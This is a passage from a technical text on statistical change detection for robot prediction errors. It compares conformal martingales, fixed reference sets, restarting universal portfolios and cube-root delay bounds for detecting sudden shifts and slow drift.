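After a year, the monitor with the 5% limit still detects the change within 23 seconds. The monitor in the last column has a shorter delay but raises up to about 315 false alarms in that year, assuming it restarts after each. For a single robot, the permanent 5% limit looks like the better choice.

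Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that when $T$ is large, their conformal version has a delay of about $\ln T/\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$, while the standard martingale's delay is proportional to $T$. They also prove that no monitor with the same limit on false alarms, even one given both distributions, can do better across all late changes. The proofs assume independent observations.

To achieve this rate without knowing the change, their method learns a new score as it runs. It builds a histogram of recent p-values and reorders the ranks so that those that have recently been too common count as high. With the published settings, the number of bars grows so slowly that the histogram has only one bar, and therefore reorders nothing, until after about $10^{111}$ observations. The result about the learned score is therefore of theoretical interest only. The restarts still work with a fixed score, but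 the delay depends on how much of the change the score reveals.

Their simulations used a fixed score, a shift of 1.2 standard deviations and a 5% false-alarm probability. For the latest change times they tested, the standard conformal martingale's median delay was about 350 times that of the restarted version. The true ratio may be higher, because they stopped any run that reached six times the length of the quiet period and counted that as the alarm. Spreading the capital over several bets without restarting it did not solve the problem.

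### A Markov chain with unknown probabilities

The conformal versions require the scores to be exchangeable before the change. Suppose a robot's wheels slip on 10% of moves that follow a clean move, but on 50% of moves that follow a slip. Slips then come in runs, so they are not exchangeable. Saha and Ramdas construct an e-detector for this kind of dependent data, a two-state Markov chain with unknown transition probabilities. The null hypothesis is that the two probabilities stay constant, whatever their values.

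For every possible pair of probabilities, a group of gamblers bets against that pair, with a new gambler joining at each step. Each gambler estimates the actual probabilities by applying the add-½ rule to the transitions since they joined. The monitor reports the total wealth of the least successful group. If nothing changes, one group is betting against the true pair, so its bets are exactly fair and the reported total is at most that group's wealth. This bounds the average run length if every gambler has weight 1 in the total, and the false-alarm probability if the weights sum to at most 1.

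After a change, the alarm comes only once every group has succeeded. Gamblers who start at the change win against pairs close to the old one. Pairs close to the new one fit the recent data well, so only gamblers who were already betting during the quiet period can win against them. The method therefore cannot detect a change that comes too early.

If the slip rate after a clean move rises from 10% to 30%, the growth rate is 0.096 per step, which gives a delay of about 144 steps for an average run length of a million. This figure is only the leading term for a late change, and learning the probabilities adds to the delay. Saha and Ramdas worked out only the two-state case and did not simulate it. They simulated the same construction on independent normal data with an unknown mean, a shift of one standard deviation after 500 steps, and an average run length of 1,000. The average delay was 17.3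 steps, compared with a theoretical benchmark of 13.8 and with 28.5 for an earlier method based on confidence sequences.

### A reference set that stays fixed

Shaer and colleagues avoid contamination by comparing every new score with the same $n$ reference scores. Their $p$ is the share of reference scores that are no larger than the new one. Before a change, $p$ would be uniform if the reference set were infinite, but a finite set permanently shifts its mean away from ½, typically by about $1/\sqrt{12n}$. Betting on this shift causes a false alarm after about $6n$ steps, as with the frozen prediction sets in the previous section.

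To prevent this, Shaer and colleagues charge for every bet. A bet of size $\eta$ between −1 and 1 multiplies the wealth by

$$b(\eta, p) = 1 + \kappa\left[\eta\left(p - \tfrac12\right) - |\eta|\,\epsilon\right], \qquad \epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $\kappa = 1/(\tfrac12 + \epsilon)$ keeps the factor between 0 and 2. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the reference set is accurate to within $\epsilon$ everywhere, and the charge then cancels any gain from its bias. Including the chance of a bad reference set, the false-alarm probability is at most $\alpha + (1-\alpha)\delta$. With $\alpha = 5\%$ and $\delta = 10\%$, the values in their synthetic experiments, this is 14.5%.

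With a fixed reference set, evidence no longer fades after a change, but small changes may produce none. With 1,000 reference scores and $\delta = 10\%$, $\epsilon$ is 0.039, so the mean of $p$ has to move by more than 0.039 before any constant bet can make wealth grow. For normal scores, that takes a shift of about 0.14 standard deviations. A fixed reference set is therefore not always better than a growing one. If a shift of 0.1 standard deviations occurs after 1,000 steps, this test can never detect it, while the best possible bets with a growing set could be expected to reach a wealth of 20 about 1,500 steps after the change. On photographs with artificial corruption, the fixed set gave faster alarms than the standard conformal martingale only when it had about 500 or more reference images.

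The fixed set also does not reduce the wealth lost during the quiet period, and the charge adds to that loss. Shaer and colleagues learn the bet from past data and set it to zero whenever it is smaller than 0.1. This helps, but a higher cut-off would also slow the reaction to a real change, and the best cut-off depends on how long the quiet period will be.

### Restarting the bets as a portfolio

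In *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026) found that the test by Shaer and colleagues detected a sudden shift of one standard deviation with a median delay of 24 steps when the shift came immediately, and 216 steps when it came after 4,000 steps without a shift.

Their own method keeps the fixed reference set and the charge, but chooses the bets as an investor would choose a portfolio. A bet of any size is equivalent to dividing the wealth among three assets: cash, an "up" asset that pays $b(1, p)$ and a "down" asset that pays $b(-1, p)$. With $\epsilon = 0.039$, a score with $p = 0.9$ multiplies money in the up asset by 1.67 and money in the down asset by 0.19. A score with $p = 0.5$ reduces the money in each by about 7%.

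This allows Liu and colleagues to use a *universal portfolio*, which Thomas Cover published in 1991. It spreads the capital over every possible fixed division among the assets and lets each part grow or shrink. It has no settings to tune, and after $m$ steps its log-wealth is at most $\ln(2m+1)$ below that of the best fixed division. Liu and colleagues start a new universal portfolio at every step, with shares of the capital that sum to 1 and shrink about as slowly as the weights above. The portfolio that starts after 4,000 quiet steps has lost nothing during them, but it receives only about 2.5 millionths of the capital, so it must gain about 16 units of log-wealth to raise an alarm by itself.

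In simulations of sudden shifts, the detection delay rose by only 2.2 to 3.8 steps each time the quiet period became $e$ times as long. After 4,000 quiet steps, the new test detected 90% of shifts of one standard deviation within 72 steps, while the older test needed 245. On corrupted photographs, with 1,000 reference images and 8,000 clean images before the corruption, the median delay was 51 for the new test and 245 for the older one. The older test was faster on the photographs only when the corruption started after 125 clean images, because it places no bets during a warm-up period, which avoids early losses.

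The proven guarantee is far weaker than these results. For the shift of one standard deviation after 4,000 steps, the bound on the expected delay is about 16,000 steps. Computation is also a problem for a monitor that has to run indefinitely, because even with a fast algorithm, the total time grows slightly faster than the square of the number of steps, and the memory grows with the square. At ten steps a second, one hour of operation would require storing on the order of a billion numbers, so a robot would need an approximation that uses less time and memory, for instance one that starts new portfolios less often. The theory also assumes that the scores are independent and that they jump to a new distribution and stay there, although Liu and colleagues also tested gradual shifts.

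## How much slow drift can be detected, and how soon

Most of the delays given so far are for sudden changes, but a wheel wears down a little with every turn, so the prediction errors caused by wear grow gradually. Krieger, Pollak and Yakir (2003), in *Surveillance of a simple linear regression*, found virtually no literature on detecting gradual changes as data arrive. Their practical example was a slowly deteriorating machine, and as a first approximation they modelled the deterioration as a straight line. We can use the same model to work out how long a betting monitor needs to detect gradual drift.

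### The cube-root law

Suppose the standardised errors are independent draws from $N(0,1)$ while the model is right, and that their mean then rises by $c$ standard deviations per step, so that $X_i$ follows $N(ci, 1)$. A gambler who knows $c$ bets on a shift of $ci$ at step $i$, which has a growth rate of $c^2i^2/2$. After $t$ steps, the expected log-wealth is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{t}\frac{c^2 i^2}{2} \approx \frac{c^2t^3}{6}, \qquad\text{which reaches } \ln\tfrac1\alpha \text{ at}\qquad t = \left(\frac{6\ln(1/\alpha)}{c^2}\right)^{1/3}.$$

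For $\alpha = 5\%$ and a robot that makes ten decisions a second, this gives:

| Drift per step, $c$ | Time to drift one standard deviation | Steps to a wealth of 20 | Shift by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 seconds | 56 | 0.56 |
| 0.001 | 100 seconds | 262 | 0.26 |
| 0.0001 | 17 minutes | 1,216 | 0.12 |
| 0.000000039 | 30 days | 229,000 (6.4 hours) | 0.009 |

A drift ten times slower takes 4.6 times as long to detect, so the shift is smaller when the alarm comes. Detection times vary between runs, and with $c = 0.001$ about two-thirds of the alarms come between steps 190 and 310.

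Half of the evidence accumulates in the last fifth of the time before detection, so reducing $\alpha$ from 5% to 0.01% raises the delay only from 262 to 381 steps. If the drift starts only after an hour, a monitor that spreads its capital over all possible starting times needs about 478 steps to detect it.

The last row of the table is unrealistic. To exploit a shift of 0.009 standard deviations, the gambler would have to know the model's average error more precisely than that, and few learned models are that accurate. The model's original error would probably trigger an alarm before the drift mattered.

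### Why no valid test can do much better

The Kullback–Leibler divergence of $t$ drifting errors from $t$ errors that follow the model is also $c^2t^3/6$. Whether a monitor has raised an alarm is a yes-or-no summary of the data, and summarising data cannot increase the divergence. Suppose a monitor is certain to raise an alarm eventually under the drift, and has a false-alarm probability of at most $\alpha$. If $\tau$ is the time of the alarm, it follows that

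$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{c^2\tau^3}{6}\right] \ge \ln\frac1\alpha$$

up to the same approximation. For $c = 0.001$, the average of $\tau^3$ therefore cannot be below about $262^3$, and the gambler who knows the slope comes very close to this minimum.

At a false-alarm probability of 5%, the most powerful fixed-length test needs 201 steps for an even chance of detecting this drift. The betting monitor needs about 240 steps but does not require choosing the number of steps in advance.

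*Detecting a Change in Regression* (Yakir, Krieger and Pollak, 1999) proves a corresponding limit for the average run length. If a shift follows a known curve $\gamma(i)$, the information after $n$ steps is $I(n) = \sum_{i \le n}\gamma(i)^2/2$. When $I(n)$ grows roughly like a power of $n$, no detector with an average run length of at least $A$ can have a worst-case expected delay much below the time at which $I(n)$ reaches $\ln A$. $I(n)$ grows linearly for a constant shift and like $n^3$ for a straight-line drift $\gamma(i) = ci$. With $c = 0.001$ and an average run length of a million, the limit is about 436 steps. *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations* (2021) includes a shift that grows exponentially, for which the time needed to collect a given amount of evidence grows only like the logarithm of that amount.

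### Bets for an unknown slope

In practice, the gambler does not know the slope. The next table shows approximately how long different bets take to detect the drift when $c = 0.001$ and the betting starts at the same time as the drift.

| Bet | Steps to a wealth of 20 |
|---|---|
| The real slope | 262 |
| Slopes spread over $N(0,\,0.001^2)$ | 291 |
| Slopes spread over $N(0,\,0.01^2)$ | 331 |
| Best constant shift, 0.144 | 288 |
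| Constant shifts spread over $N(0,1)$ | 351 |
| Constant shift of 0.5 | 523 |
| Average of the last 126 errors | 305 |

The best constant bet takes only 10% longer than the ideal one to reach a given log-wealth. At time $t$ its log-wealth is $c^2t^3/8$ instead of $c^2t^3/6$, and the time needed increases only by the cube root of the ratio between them. If the gambler can also choose when to start, the best constant bet begins a third of the way through the drift and takes only 4% longer than the ideal.

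This explains two results from a simulation in *Multi-Sensor Slope Change Detection* (Cao, Xie and Gebraeel, 2015). A detector designed for a sudden shift found a straight-line drift almost as fast as one designed for the drift, but was much worse at estimating when the drift began. An operator who only needs an alarm can therefore use the simpler bets, but one who wants to know which transitions to discard should fit a slope.

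Subtracting each error from the next turns the drift into a constant shift, but Cao, Xie and Gebraeel advise against it because the differences have a mean of only $c$ and twice the variance of the errors. With $c = 0.001$, a gambler who treated the differences as independent would expect to wait about 12 million steps to detect the drift.

The bet in the last row of the table follows the drift by estimating the current shift from an average of recent errors. A short average is noisy and a long one lags behind the drift, and the best length is roughly $(2/c^2)^{1/3}$ errors, or 126 for this slope. Yakir and colleagues use the shortest possible average, betting at each step on a shift equal to the previous error. They prove that this is optimal to first order for a wide range of growing shifts, as the average run length goes to infinity. It works poorly for slow drift because the noise in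 a single error lowers expected log-wealth by half a unit per step. Expected log-wealth starts to rise only when the shift exceeds one standard deviation, which takes 1,000 steps at this slope.

### Reference sets, tolerances and refitting

The figures so far assume a known pre-drift error distribution. Monitors designed without this assumption lose some of the evidence. The next table assumes an otherwise ideal gambler. Every row after the first is an approximation for small shifts and ignores sampling noise in the reference set.

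| Design | $c = 0.001$ | $c = 0.0001$ |
|---|---|---|
| Bets against an exact model | 262 | 1,216 |
| Growing reference set, no earlier scores | 416 | 1,930 |
| Growing reference set, 1,000 earlier scores | 278 | 1,483 |
| Sliding window of 250 scores | 500 | 38,500 |
| Robust model, tolerance of 0.1 | 362 | 2,216 |
| Model refitted to the last 100 errors | 2,400 | 240,000 |

If the reference set grows with each new score and the drift starts with the first one, the set has a mean of about $ct/2$ after $t$ steps. A new score exceeds that mean by only $ct/2$ on average, so the total log-wealth is $c^2t^3/24$ and the alarm takes $4^{1/3} \approx 1.6$ times as long as with a fixed, drift-free reference set.

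Better bets cannot avoid this cost. A test of exchangeability must not raise an alarm on errors that all follow $N(ct/2, 1)$, and the divergence of the drifting errors from this distribution is exactly the same $c^2t^3/24$, to leading order. Earlier scores help because they show where the drift began. With $N$ of them, the log-wealth is

$$c^2\left(\frac{t^3}{6} - \frac{t^4}{8(N+t)}\right).$$

Once a sliding window of $w$ scores contains only drifting data, its mean lags the current mean by a constant $cw/2$, so the growth rate stays at $c^2w^2/8$ however far the errors have moved. A window of 250 scores is adequate for the faster drift but nearly useless for the slower one.

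*Robust model.* If the model permits a mean error of up to $b$, the drift takes $b/c$ steps to leave the permitted range, and only the excess then counts as evidence. The total delay is

$$\frac bc + \left(\frac{6\ln(1/\alpha)}{c^2}\right)^{1/3}.$$

With a tolerance of 0.1, the waiting time is more than half of the total delay for slopes below about 0.00006. For the month-long drift, the wait is three days, followed by 6.4 hours of betting. The wait is harmless if the safety proof covers the whole permitted range. In that case, only the further drift in the errors before the alarm matters to the operator, and for this slope it is 0.009 standard deviations.

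The deduction that Shaer and colleagues apply to each bet has a similar effect. With 2,000 reference scores and $\delta = 10\%$, it cancels the evidence from a shift of up to about 0.1 standard deviations, whether or not the safety proof covers such a shift.

*Refitting.* If the model corrects its predictions by the average of the last 100 errors, the remaining error settles at about $50c$, which is 0.05 for the faster drift and 0.005 for the slower one. A model that also fits the trend may leave no steady error. Besides watching a frozen copy of the model, the operator can record the corrections, since their total grows almost as fast as the drift.

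### What "forgetting" means

In Vovk's paper on the power of forgetting, "forgetting" means basing bets on less than the full record, not discarding old data as a sliding window does. A conformal gambler forgets in this sense by seeing only the p-values.

One of his examples uses normal observations with variance 1 and an unknown but constant mean. The differences between the first observation and the later ones have the same distribution whatever the mean is, so a gambler who sees only these differences can place fair bets. For example, a ticket that costs 1 could pay 1.92 if the second observation lies within 1 of the first, and nothing otherwise. The same ticket is worth 1.31 to someone who knows the mean and sees that the first observation equals it. The bet is therefore fair only if the gambler sees the differences without the value of the first observation. For a straight-line drift,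 the differences retain a divergence of $c^2t^3/24$, the same as in the calculation for a growing reference set. The divergence would be larger if the starting level were known.

Vovk distinguishes this from forgetting the order of the observations, which is harmless only for someone who fully trusts that the data are exchangeable. When testing exchangeability over a fixed number of observations, all the evidence is in their order. For example, under slow drift each error can look normal on its own, and the drift is detectable only because later errors tend to be larger.

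*Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) gives another reason why forgetting need not reduce power. If a user cares only about alternatives that affect the retained statistic, the forgotten details are irrelevant. This applies to drift as long as the statistic preserves it. Ranks preserve small shifts of normal errors very well, and a bet that increases linearly with the rank takes only about 1.5% longer to detect them than a bet on the errors themselves.

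### Drift that levels off or turns back

Wear can level off. Suppose the mean error rises to 0.1 standard deviations and stays there. Against an exact model, log-wealth then keeps growing by 0.005 per step, and the alarm comes after about 666 steps for $c = 0.001$ and 1,266 for $c = 0.0001$.

With a growing reference set, the new level gradually becomes normal. If the drift stops at a shift of $L$ after $N$ quiet scores, the total expected log-wealth can never exceed

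$$\frac{L^2N}{2} + \frac{L^3}{6c}.$$

For $L = 0.1$ and $c = 0.001$, it takes 566 quiet scores for this limit to reach $\ln 20$. For $c = 0.0001$, 266 are enough, because the slower drift spends more time at intermediate levels and leaves more old scores for comparison. A sliding window loses all evidence of the change once it contains only scores from the new level.

If the drift reverses, the model may be accurate again before there is enough evidence to raise an alarm. If the error rises by $c$ per step for $m$ steps and then falls at the same rate, the log-wealth reaches at most $c^2m^3/3$ on average. With $c = 0.001$, the error must rise for about 208 steps for this bound to reach $\ln 20$. Reaching the bound also requires bets that track the error as it falls. If the bets instead assume that the error keeps rising, the average log-wealth starts to fall when the error is a third of the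 way back.

A drift that stays inside the tolerance of a robust model should not raise an alarm, and the chance that it ever does is at most $\alpha$. The tolerance has to apply to the current error, but the risk monitor of Podkopaev and Ramdas applies it to the average error since deployment. Suppose the operator tolerates an increase of five percentage points in the rate of large errors, and after 10,000 steps without drift the rate starts rising by one point every 1,000 steps. The current rate passes the limit 5,000 steps after the drift begins. The average takes 16,180 steps, and by then the current rate is 16 points above its starting level. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a separate test at every step, which would remove most of this lag, but the guarantee is then on the average run length, the mean time to a false alarm.

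### Experiments with gradual drift

The experiments by Liu and colleagues included three straight-line drifts. They compared scores with 2,000 reference scores and ran each setting 100 times. These are the median delays for their restarting portfolio, for the test by Shaer and colleagues and for a standard conformal martingale:

| Drift per step | Quiet steps | Restarting portfolio | Fixed reference set, Shaer and colleagues | Standard conformal |
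|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.015 | 0 | 65 | 64 | 67 |
| 0.015 | 600 | 81 | 98 | 104 |
| 0.015 | 4,000 | 88 | 179 | 197 |
| 0.03 | 0 | 41 | 43 | 47 |
| 0.03 | 600 | 56 | 70 | 77 |
| 0.03 | 4,000 | 60 | 142 | 161 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 31 | 33 | 38 |
| 0.05 | 600 | 44 | 57 | 64 |
| 0.05 | 4,000 | 47 | 126 | 146 |

All three methods detected the drift in every run that had no false alarm. With 600 quiet steps, the restarting portfolio and the test by Shaer and colleagues each gave one false alarm in 100 runs at every slope, and the standard martingale gave none. With 4,000 quiet steps, no method gave any. On 100 separate streams of 4,500 steps without drift, the standard martingale raised alarms on two streams and the other methods raised none.

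These drifts reach one standard deviation in 67, 33 and 20 steps, so they are not slow. When they began after 4,000 quiet steps, the mean had moved by 1.3, 1.8 and 2.4 standard deviations by the time the restarting portfolio raised its alarm.

For that quiet period, the cube-root law predicts delays of about 75, 47 and 34 steps when it includes the 16 units of log-wealth that a late-starting portfolio has to gain. The measured delays were longer, at 88, 60 and 47 steps, partly because a single score can multiply the wealth by at most 1.9, so evidence stops accumulating faster once the shift is large. A slow drift triggers the alarm well before the shift gets that large, but the charge on bets then matters more. For $c = 0.001$ after 4,000 quiet steps, the same approximations give a delay of about 550 steps, nearly 100 of them due to the charge. Nobody has yet checked this figure by simulation.

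The theorem on detection delay covers only sudden, lasting changes, so it does not apply to these runs. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest portfolios that can follow a changing alternative. Their results show why these might help. With the slowest drift and no quiet period, the portfolio took 65 steps to raise an alarm, while the constant bet that would have earned the most over the whole run took 76. The large errors at the end of the run made the best constant bet far too aggressive for the beginning.

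### Pooling and direction

A slow drift is easier to find when many measurements share it. Cao, Xie and Gebraeel show that sensors with slopes $c_n$ and noise levels $\sigma_n$ act like a single sensor with a slope of

$$\Delta = \sqrt{\sum_n c_n^2/\sigma_n^2}.$$

If 100 sensors all drift by 0.001 standard deviations per step, the ideal delay falls from 262 steps to 56.

The monitor usually has to identify which sensors are drifting. Cao, Xie and Gebraeel simulated 100 sensors, ten of which drifted by 0.01 per step. With an average run length of 5,000, their method detected the drift after an average of 54 steps, or 39 when it learned from recent data which sensors were likely to be affected. By the cube-root law, detection would take about 80 steps with a single drifting sensor, and about 37 with ten if it were known which ten were drifting. They also applied their method to simulated aircraft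 engines with 21 sensors each. From the estimated start and slopes of the drift, they predicted the engines' total lifetimes with an average error of about 10%.

Pooling errors from different states works in the same way but can also hide a drift. Take the 26 combinations of cell and action on the 13-cell line, and suppose the robot visits them equally often. One monitor bets on the average shift over all of them. The other keeps 26 separate records, each with an alarm threshold of 520. For $c = 0.001$, the approximate delays are:

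| Where the errors drift | Pooled | Separate records |
|---|---|---|
| Upwards in all 26 combinations | 262 | 990 |
| Upwards in one combination | 2,300 | 990 |
| Upwards in 13, downwards in 13 | No detection | 990 |

In the first and last rows, chance variation in one of the 26 records will often make the separate monitors raise an alarm earlier. An operator who cannot guess the pattern can split the capital between pooled and separate bets. This requires each bet to be fair given the full history, which is true of bets against a dynamics model.

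The sign of the error matters even more for slow drift than for a sudden change. For a small shift $\mu$, the signed error gives a growth rate of $\mu^2/2$, while the absolute error gives only about $\mu^4/4$. Monitoring absolute errors raises the ideal delay from 262 to nearly 600 steps with $c = 0.001$, and from 1,216 to about 3,600 with $c = 0.0001$. Keeping the sign and putting half the capital on each direction adds far less delay, taking 281 steps with $c = 0.001$.

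A bet on the direction of errors misses errors that grow equally on both sides. A bet on their spread could detect this growth, raising an alarm after about 208 steps if the standard deviation rises by 0.001 per step. In several dimensions, a score that measures drift to the right misses forward drift.

The recency predictor that Luo and colleagues tested on the taxiing aircraft learns the direction from the data. They warn against monitoring only whether the robot succeeds at its task. A bolt can loosen for weeks and affect the robot's performance only when it falls out.
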